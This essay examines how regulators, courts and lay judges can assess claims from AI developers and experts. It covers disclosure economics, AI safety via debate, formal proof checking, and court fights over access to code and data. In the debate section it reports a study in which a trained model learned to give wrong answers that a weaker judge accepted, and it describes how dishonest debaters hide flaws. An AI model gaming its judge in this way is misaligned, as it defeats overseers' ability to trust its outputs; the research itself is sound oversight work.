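Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. She holds that public policy can rest on science that citizens don't understand and still be democratic, provided they can judge whom to trust. To do that, they need to assess a scientist's expertise, honesty, and willingness to answer criticism from other researchers, and to know whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson argues that a person with a high-school education and web access can find public signs of each of these.

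One ranking of expertise runs from laypersons up through active researchers to the leaders of the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review and repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without replying to them. Laypeople can spot this failure to reply without knowing who is right. If a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales and an opponent just repeats that no transitional fossils exist, the opponent has not responded. But an opponent who replied, wrongly, that two of the fossils were reptiles would pass this test, so it detects only crude evasion.

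Anderson tried her criteria on climate change, using Wikipedia and the first few results of a web search. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming, and endorsements from 32 national science academies. Dissenters claimed 31,072 signatures on a petition, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. This is good evidence that laypeople can judge whom to trust when a field is mature and publishes its work.

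The criteria work less well for a dispute over a new AI model:

- A ranking by publications and prizes may put a famous professor who has never tested a frontier model above a company engineer who has tested several.
- Conflicts of interest count against almost every witness a developer could send.
- Anderson distrusts scientists who withhold data "for no good reason", but a layperson can't easily tell a developer's real security reasons from an excuse.

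Her test for evasion applies better to AI, because a committee can notice when a developer repeats that a model cannot help attackers after an outsider has published a case in which it did.

People who can judge trustworthiness may still not do so. Anderson reports that the share of Americans who thought claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated rose from 30% in 2006 to 48% in 2010. She blames misleading news coverage, social segregation by political opinion, and people's tendency to trust experts whose conclusions suit their values. In an experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants supposed authors with strong academic credentials. When the authors described global warming as a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as trustworthy experts, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values.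 When the same authors called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted them. Legislators with firm views on regulating technology companies may well judge AI experts similarly.

Much of Anderson's case also depends on experts having reached a consensus. Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* relies on consensus too, proposing that courts ask whether the scientific community believes a drug causes a disease instead of whether it does. On some general questions about AI, a forum can consult something like a consensus statement, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, but one is unlikely to exist on whether a particular developer tested last month's model properly.

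Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms. A private citizen can do that, but a regulator deciding whether a model should stay on the market can't, because doing nothing keeps it there.

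## What a weaker judge can learn from better-informed parties

A regulator that can't wait for experts to agree can still learn something from parties who know more than it does, even if it trusts none of them. Economists have studied what a regulator can infer from what a party chooses to reveal, and computer scientists have studied how a weak judge can check the work of a much stronger party. Their results are precise, but they rest on assumptions that often don't hold when a forum judges an AI developer.

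### Reading a developer's silence

Suppose every developer takes the same safety test, which gives a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and all five scores are equally common. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. Each developer wants the judge's estimate of its score to be as high as possible.

If every developer stayed silent, the judge would estimate 3, the average. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing. Once they do, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, and the judge's estimate for a silent developer falls to 2. A developer with a 3 then does better by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 1.5, so a developer with a 2 publishes too. Only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain, so the judge can read silence as the worst score.

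Economists call this process unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) and a paper on warranties by Sanford Grossman from the same year showed that it can lead to full disclosure even when no law requires it. Suijs, a researcher on corporate disclosure, says this result requires disclosure to be truthful and costless. An AI developer can often say that publishing would reveal a trade secret or help attackers, which makes its silence harder to interpret.

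The judge also has to know that the developer has a score. Suppose five out of ten developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't, while the other five scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developers with a 1 and a 2 can stay silent and look the same as the five that have no score. If the judge expects an untested model to be average, its best estimate for a silent developer is 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6, and the developer with a 1 gains more than a point and a half by saying nothing.

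With frontier models, the judge may not know that a test exists. A regulator can ask why a company left out a well-known benchmark, but it can't conclude anything from the omission of an internal test it doesn't know about. A developer could therefore run twenty tests and publish only the five best results. This is a good reason to make developers list every test they ran, including those whose results they withhold.

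Expertise asymmetry stops the process at the start, because a judge that can't tell a 5 from a 2 will keep its estimate at 3 whatever the developer publishes. Even the developer with the best score then has no reason to publish. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) concerns another exception, in which the party with the information is unsure what its audience prefers. For example, a high score on a hacking test might please a customer but alarm a regulator.

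### Setting informed parties against each other

To interpret silence correctly, a judge has to think about why a party might be silent. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered a judge who instead takes the available evidence at face value. They found that competition between informed parties can lead even this judge to the decision it would make with all the facts, provided the parties' interests are opposed enough. Whenever the judge is about to decide differently, at least one party must prefer the fully informed decision and be able to produce the missing facts.

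Suppose a regulator can approve, restrict or ban a model, and would restrict it if it knew all the facts. If the developer shows only its good results and the regulator leans towards approval, a campaign group that wants strict rules has a reason to produce the bad results. The developer likewise has a reason to produce the good results if the group shows only the bad ones and the regulator leans towards a ban. The regulator ends up restricting the model without asking what either side left out.

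Adversarial trials rely on much the same idea. The argument assumes that neither side can fabricate evidence and that both know the relevant facts. The second assumption usually fails for AI, since outsiders lack the developer's records. The parties' interests also have to conflict on the point the judge needs to learn about. Two rival developers may each want the regulator to think badly of the other's model, but if both rely on the same weak test, neither gains by exposing its weakness.

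Competition between better-informed parties makes up for a judge's lack of suspicion much better than for a lack of expertise. Milgrom and Roberts's unsophisticated judge is naive about motives but understands each piece of evidence once somebody produces it. A parliamentary committee usually knows that the company has something to sell but can't tell what a test record means.

Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, drops the assumption that evidence is honest. In this model, a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how it behaved. The threat of a fine can then deter bad conduct even if the judge never learns the truth directly. For instance, a regulator might demand dated logs of every test, which a careful developer already has and a careless one would have to invent. This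 probably works less well than it used to, since convincing logs are now easy to fake with an AI model.

### Checking work that the judge couldn't do

In an interactive proof, a weak judge questions a strong party that it doesn't trust. For example, a colour-blind judge can find out whether two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The judge holds one in each hand, puts both behind their back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the other person whether they were swapped. Someone who can see a difference will always answer correctly, but someone who is bluffing has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the judge can therefore be almost certain that the balls differ in colour, even though they can't see the difference.

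*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate between two strong, equally capable AI systems. The systems argue for competing answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all. But Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too. The other debater, Bob, points to a half with a wrong figure. Alice then has to divide that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and Alice has made a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge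 only has to check that Alice's figures add up in each round and whether that last number is prime.

Irving and colleagues' theorem covers a very large class of problems:

*For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.*

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same kind of judge heard only one party, it could settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with evidence that is easy to check. Computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

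The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation made up of yes-or-no operations. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. The judge reads log₂(*s*) bits to find out which step Bob means, one for Alice's result at that step and two for its inputs. For a calculation with about a billion steps, this is 33 bits.

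### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob always finds the false step, but real debaters can't always do this. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update*, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fairly quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who insists that it is prime can pick some number X and argue that it has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can also claim that there is a mistake somewhere in the honest debater's argument, so the judge hears two long arguments and two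 vague objections.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular example would defeat debate, but they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They keep adding sub-claims that sound reasonable and that each have about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. If ten such sub-claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 1 in 1,024, but nobody knows which are false. A developer could honestly write a long safety argument with the same defect, and neither the developer nor the forum would know where it fails.

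Newer debate rules deal with part of the problem by rejecting fragile arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice breaks a claim into parts and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to point to an estimate that is too high or too low. If her argument has a flaw that neither debater can find, she can't do this reliably, and Bob wins. But Alice also loses with correct arguments that small changes in the estimates would overturn. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

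Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain fragility with an example. Suppose there are 99 papers on a question, and a claim counts as true if most of them correctly support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has about a 96% chance of catching an error by checking ten of them at random. But if Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough to overturn it, and Bob may have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can win just by showing that the argument is this fragile.

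The claim that a model cannot help any attacker is fragile in the same way, because one working method would refute it. A forum with limited expertise would find it easier to check a claim that remains true despite a few errors, such as the claim that the safeguards stop most attempts of a certain kind.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels it received.

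In later experiments with people and language models, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but much less reliably when the judge could see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from debaters passing on facts from the text. If so, debate was partly making up for the judge's lack of access to the text, which is easier than making up for a lack of expertise.

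In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers made sure that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

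| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | A single adviser arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The improvements for people who saw a debate were statistically significant, as were GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and for people with a single adviser were not. Debate clearly helped people more than listening to one side, but 58% is not much better than chance. When people were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% of their judgments were correct, though only 28% of judgments were that confident.

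Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They asked weaker models to decide whether a stronger model had solved a programming or logic problem, with or without a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, a committee that records an outside researcher's objections without checking them may well gain nothing from them.

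Debate can also protect a judge from a party that is learning how to fool it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever the judge, a weaker Gemini model, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model increasingly produced wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because the judge favoured long answers and a critic with no limit won almost every time by writing more and more.

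These researchers could score the judges because they knew the right answers. Their debaters were also closely matched, and were often two copies of the same model. A developer and its critics are rarely so evenly matched, and most claims about what a new model will do can't be checked against known answers.

### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes take the place of the opposing debater. A formal proof is one checked exhaustively against the fundamental rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), and in practice a computer does the checking.

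On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No person could read it all, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

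Using several programs matters because a checker can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a brief rush of discoveries in Lean and other systems. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

The checks didn't require anyone to understand the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a draft guide for human readers. On 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove.

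A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a particular line of code, but people have to check that the line means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

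It is easy to get a formal statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Some statements also need thousands of lines of definitions that somebody has to check. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

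### Why "this model is safe" has no agreed statement

A forum could rely on a formal proof about an AI model without understanding it, if specialists agreed on what the proof had to establish. They have not agreed on what a proof of "this model is safe" would have to establish. To state that claim formally, somebody would have to specify which tools and later modifications count as part of the model, which attackers to consider and how much harm is acceptable. Much of this concerns people and events outside the computer.

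Engineers can formalise narrower claims, such as "the model never outputs any text on this list". But an attacker might get the same information in different words, so the claim could be true of a dangerous model. This mistake is worse than the one about Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody can prove a false statement in Lean unless the checker has a bug, so engineers would notice the mistake about zero when the proof failed. The checker would accept a proof of a safety claim that is true but too weak.

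Cryptographic proofs about a model's computation have a similar limit. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and later prove that a given answer came from those weights, without revealing the weights. It could attach such proofs to both its test results and its commercial service to show a regulator that it had tested the model it was selling. With COMPAS, equivant could prove it had applied the same formula to every defendant while keeping the formula secret. But a defendant would still not know whether the formula was accurate, and the regulator would still have to judge whether the tests were hard enough.

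## Courts: expert evidence and access to proof

Courts rarely get a proof that a computer can check, so they decide technical disputes by hearing from people who disagree. They have rules about which experts a jury may hear and which documents and software one side must show the other. Someone suing an AI developer depends on both kinds of rules, because even an excellent expert can do little without documents or software to examine.

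### How a court hears a technical claim

Suppose the victim of an attack sues a developer that claimed in its risk report that its model could not seriously help an attacker. In an American court, each side normally chooses and pays its own experts. The victim's expert writes a report arguing that the developer's tests of the model were too weak, and the developer's expert writes one defending them. Each side's lawyers then question the other's expert under oath. Before a jury hears either expert, the judge can exclude one whose methods aren't reliable enough.

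American courts use two main tests of reliability. Under the older one, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a method counts as reliable if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The judge has to find out what scientists think of the method but doesn't have to assess the science, as would also be the case under Cheng's consensus rule.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method themselves. The Manhattan Institute lists the factors they should consider: whether the theory has been or could be tested, whether it has passed peer review, how often the technique produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony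 rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. A proposed Rule 707 would extend similar requirements to machine output offered without an expert. Many states follow *Daubert*, but some keep the older *Frye* test.

Both tests are hard to apply to AI. Under *Frye*, the judge would look for general acceptance in a young field whose methods keep changing. Under *Daubert*, the judge would want an error rate, but nobody knows how often testers miss a dangerous ability in a model. The developer's expert would face the same difficulty, but the developer would still have the advantage, because the victim usually has the burden of proof and would probably lose if the judge excluded both experts.

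Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge who can't follow the dispute can appoint an expert, who reports to both sides and whom both can cross-examine. Federal judges seldom do this, partly because they expect the parties to produce the evidence. The judge can also appoint a special master, often a lawyer with technical experience, to supervise the exchange of evidence or recommend findings. In patent cases, judges often hold a tutorial at which the parties or a neutral specialist explain the technology. A few hours of teaching can help a judge follow the experts' debate, but won't enable the judge to settle it.

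In Germany, by contrast, the court normally chooses the expert. The parties can object to the choice, question the expert and submit reports from their own specialists, though the judge treats those reports as part of a party's argument. A court-appointed expert has less reason to favour either party. But the judge has to choose the expert before hearing other experts disagree, which makes a bad choice hard to notice. In a case about frontier models, the judge would also have few experts to choose from, and many of them have worked for a developer.

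### Whether judges can assess scientific method

*Daubert* requires more of judges than *Frye* does, and lawyers soon disagreed about whether judges could apply it well. *Examining the Effects of the Daubert Trilogy on Expert Evidence Practices*, by Flores and Richardson, cites David Faigman, who argued that judges might struggle because they knew too little about scientific method, and Merlyn Clark, who thought judges were capable.

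In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative national sample of 400 state judges. Most could explain peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in twenty clearly understood error rates or falsifiability (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong). The judges therefore best understood the *Daubert* criteria that let them rely on other people's opinions.

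Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether peer review and the soundness of a study affect judges' decisions to admit expert evidence. Judges read a description of an expert's psychological research, which varied in whether it had passed peer review and whether the study was sound. The flawed versions lacked a control group, left room for the experimenter's expectations to affect the results, or had a confound, meaning another difference between the groups that could explain the result. Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither peer review nor the soundness of the study affected their decisions.

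Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher, and the confounded study lower, than untrained judges did. But the trained judges were no better at marking down a study for a missing control group or possible experimenter bias.

Judges seem to have become stricter after *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a survey of how judges handle challenges to experts, cites Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill's 2001 study of published opinions. The likelihood that an expert's reliability came up was 68 to 71% in the four years before the decision and 76 to 89% in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable. Kovera and McAuliff's results are a reason not to assume that judges also became more accurate.

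Defenders of the system reply that judges don't have to find flaws themselves, because the other side's lawyers and experts will point them out. The judges in the experiment read one expert's research with nobody to criticise it, so the experiment may understate how well judges do in a real case. But lawyers have to recognise a weak study before they can attack it. When the same researchers later gave lawyers a similar task, the soundness of the study made no difference to whether the lawyers would ask a judge to exclude it. An opposing expert could advise them, but would need to see the evidence first.

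### Chubbs, Pickett and the code behind a DNA match

Courts have argued for more than a decade over access to TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples too small or too mixed for traditional methods. It produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits the theory that the defendant contributed DNA with how well it fits the theory that an unrelated person did. Scientists have no true value to check a likelihood ratio against, whereas they can check a breathalyser against a blood test.

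In 2012, California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. According to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), one laboratory estimated that the main DNA profile from the victim would match about 1 in 10,000 African Americans. A computer program called TrueAllele calculated that the match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The defence wanted to see the program's source code, the instructions its programmers had written, to question this result. The trial judge ordered disclosure and, when the prosecution refused, excluded the TrueAllele evidence.

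The appeal court sided with the prosecution. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) explains that the court reasoned that the defence already understood the method, which patents and articles described. The court also accepted testimony and studies that came largely from the program's developer, Mark Perlin. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, according to slides by Perlin's company, Cybergenetics (2022). The slides also list the results of other methods on the same data. These range from ten thousand upwards, but three are within a factor of 100 of TrueAllele's, so the enormous number was probably not a peculiarity of TrueAllele's code, though this comparison comes from the company that sells it.

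In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of NewJersey, Appellate Division, reached the opposite conclusion about access. TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found after a fatal shooting, and Perlin testified for the prosecution. The judges looked at who had tested the program. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had carried out all 36 validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and had given professional guidance on the seventh. None of the evidence directly addressed whether the code carried out the method correctly.

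The prosecution also pointed out that eighteen courts had already refused to allow independent review of the code. The judges found that many of those courts had relied on an early Pennsylvania ruling, which relied on two studies by Perlin and co-authors, and called the result a "house of cards". Like experts who copy a colleague, courts that merely repeat an earlier ruling add little evidence by agreeing with it.

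Cybergenetics had been willing to let a defence expert look at the code, but only under supervision and with handwritten notes. The expert couldn't run the program and would have to accept automatic liability of $1 million for any breach of the terms. Perlin himself estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take about eight and a half years. The court instead ordered disclosure under a protective order, which lets experts work with secret material and punishes them if they leak it. It told trial judges facing similar requests to consider:

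- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
- how specific the request is
- how the court could protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else particular to the case

The strongest support for this decision came from FST, a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found that when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97, the program dropped some DNA locations from its calculation without notifying the user. Neither the publications about FST nor its validation materials showed that this was intended. The omissions made the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt, and the medical examiner stopped using it.

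The court's other example, a rival program called STRmix, is less convincing. The court first credits code review with finding STRmix's errors, but later acknowledges that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) also complained that some of the briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its program. Testing can find errors, but not ones that programmers introduce afterwards. FST's programmers may have added the hidden step after a validation study. Upturn, an organisation that filed a brief, said that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

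*Pickett* is still an exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele cases in which the parties fought over the source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

| Test the court applied | Refused | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye* | 12 | 1 |
| *Daubert* | 3 | 1 |
| Georgia's test, similar to *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's mixed test | 2 | 1 |

The test for expert evidence seems to have made little difference, though four *Daubert* cases are too few to be sure. All three disclosure orders came in relatively recent cases where the defence could cite errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

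### Needing evidence to get evidence

Pickett's lawyers could show why they needed TrueAllele's code because another court had already forced the release of FST's code. The first person to challenge a new kind of system has no such example. A court may ask that person to explain what the code would reveal, which is hard without seeing it. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22. They call the result the "privatization of proof," in which a private company can demand a justification for access while holding the information needed to provide one.

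Companies have two main ways to resist a request for disclosure. They can argue that the claimant doesn't need the material, because a general description is enough or because the software only advises a human who makes the decision. They can also argue that disclosure would expose trade secrets, invade users' privacy or cost too much.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a description of the COMPAS risk score in place of access to the program's method. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after a report rated him high-risk, and he argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the program calculated it. The court held that he had enough information because he could check the facts about himself that went into the score and dispute the result. It also relied on studies from other states, including one from New York, while acknowledging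 that nobody had completed such a study for Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The Wisconsin court required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that there was no Wisconsin validation study. A sentencing judge who reads this warning learns that the score may be unreliable, but not whether it is wrong about the defendant or how much weight to give it.

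Other courts have been more demanding. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. They obtained the formula and its data, and learned that the state had never tested it for accuracy or bias. In Houston, teachers challenged performance scores that could get them fired. Their expert saw part of the code but still couldn't reproduce the scores, because each one depended on the results of many other teachers and students. The judge let the software company keep its secrets, but said that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of using secret scores for such decisions. The school district later agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores the teachers couldn't verify.

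Cen and colleagues found many of their cases through news reports, a casebook and their own knowledge, so the cases show how the Catch-22 works but not how common it is.

### Workday and OpenAI

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California found the pattern of rejections suggestive enough to let his main claims proceed. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action that includes other applicants.

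Mobley now has to show that the software rejects some groups more often than others, and his lawyers have had difficulty getting the records:

- They asked for data from bias evaluations. Workday replied that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet saying that the company had tested the tool statistically for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer.
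- They asked for internal audits. Workday said these were legally privileged, and the court asked for further arguments.
- They asked for records of who applied and who was rejected. Workday said the records belonged to the employers, and the employers sent the lawyers back to Workday, whose servers held them.

Workday agreed to provide training data for a related model, but that data would not show whom the tool had rejected.

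The dispute over the word "algorithm" shows how a lack of expertise can limit access to proof. Any program that sorts job applicants produces results that a statistician can compare across groups, whatever the company calls the program. A court-appointed expert could have explained this to the judge in a few minutes, and Workday would then have had to answer the more useful question of whether it had ever made the comparison.

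In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. These claims concern disability discrimination and California employment law, according to Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that, at a hearing, the judge was sceptical of Workday's "odd" argument that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminates.

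The New York Times and other newspapers have had similar trouble in their copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI let them search its training data for their articles, but only on two virtual machines that it had set up. In November 2024, after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results disappeared from one of the machines, and each side blamed the other. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names or folder structure, so the newspapers could not reliably use it to trace their articles.

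The parties later agreed to search for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching runs of six words, a method that can miss paraphrased articles. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. In spring 2026, more than two years after the Times sued, the two sides were still gathering evidence and the court hadn't decided the main claims, according to Cen and colleagues. Few claimants could afford such a long fight for evidence.

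### A test for deciding who gets access

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that AI companies usually have and the people suing them usually lack. The examples below come from the cases they studied.

| What the claimant lacks | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, outputs, or a way to send the model questions | Loomis couldn't see how COMPAS weighed his answers |
| Data | Training, feedback and benchmark data | The newspapers had to search under OpenAI's conditions |
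| Documentation | Records of design decisions and internal knowledge | Workday withheld its audits |
| Logs | Records of the system in use | Canadian immigration officials deleted their visa-processing spreadsheets daily |
| Expertise | People who can frame requests and rebut technical claims | A Michigan court barred the claimants' expert on procedural grounds |
| Computing power | Enough to test or reproduce a system | The newspapers relied on machines that OpenAI provided |
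| Infrastructure | Tools for running and analysing a system | The newspapers lost programs they had written for their search |

One kind of access can often replace another. A company that won't release a model's weights might let an expert send the model thousands of questions, or provide its internal test results. Cen and colleagues therefore want judges to ask what combination of access would let the claimant test the claim, rather than whether the claimant should get a particular item. They propose a three-step test.

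In step 1, the judge decides whether access would make a difference by comparing what each side has under the seven headings. The judge refuses the request if the claimant can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

**Step 2: Is the request proportionate?** The judge works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the basic elements of the claim. In a hiring case, this might be permission to run test applications through the tool, details of how the employer uses it and an anonymised sample of real applications. The claimant can ask for something else if:

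benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the company's possible loss, adjusted for how likely it is.

**Step 3: Is there a safer way?** The company can't refuse access simply by saying that the material is confidential. It can suggest an alternative, such as a secure computer or a neutral expert, if the alternative is just as useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. A company that won't reveal its secret under any conditions can instead let the court assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

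Suppose in a hiring case the minimum access has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $50,000, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 4. A request for two years of applicant records, with a benefit of $600,000 and a risk of $100,000, has a ratio of 6 and passes. A request for the source code might have a benefit of $500,000. If there is a 5% chance that releasing the code would destroy a trade secret worth $10 million, the risk is also $500,000, so the ratio is 1 and the request fails.

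The test would stop a company from winning just by mentioning trade secrets, and it would give the first claimant against a new system a route to at least the minimum access. The arithmetic in the second step is less convincing. If the minimum access carried a risk of only $1,000, its ratio would be 200, and the request for applicant records would fail even though nothing about those records had changed. Measuring benefit by replacement cost is also odd, because a frontier model's weights would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to reproduce but might not help to prove a claim.

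Judges would also need expertise to apply the test, because it requires deciding what the minimum access is, whether an alternative is just as useful and how likely a leak would be. The company will usually know most about all three, but judges could appoint an expert under Rule 706 to check its answers.

A disclosure order can't help with a question that the developer can't answer either, such as why a model gave a particular reply. If the claim depends on that answer, a claimant with the burden of proof will probably lose unless the law shifts the burden to the developer.

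## Rules that ask less expertise of the forum

Whoever has the burden of proof loses when a court can't work out what happened. Lawmakers can therefore change the outcome of technical disputes without teaching judges any science, by making the developer bear the risk that nobody can explain the harm. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The developer can produce evidence about its system more easily than anyone else.
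2. It will produce that evidence if it would otherwise lose money or the right to sell its product.
3. The forum can assess what the developer produces.

If all three are true, a forum can reach fair decisions without knowing much about AI. The first is mostly right, except on questions that the developer can't answer either. The second is plausible. The third is much more doubtful, and some rules depend on it more than others.

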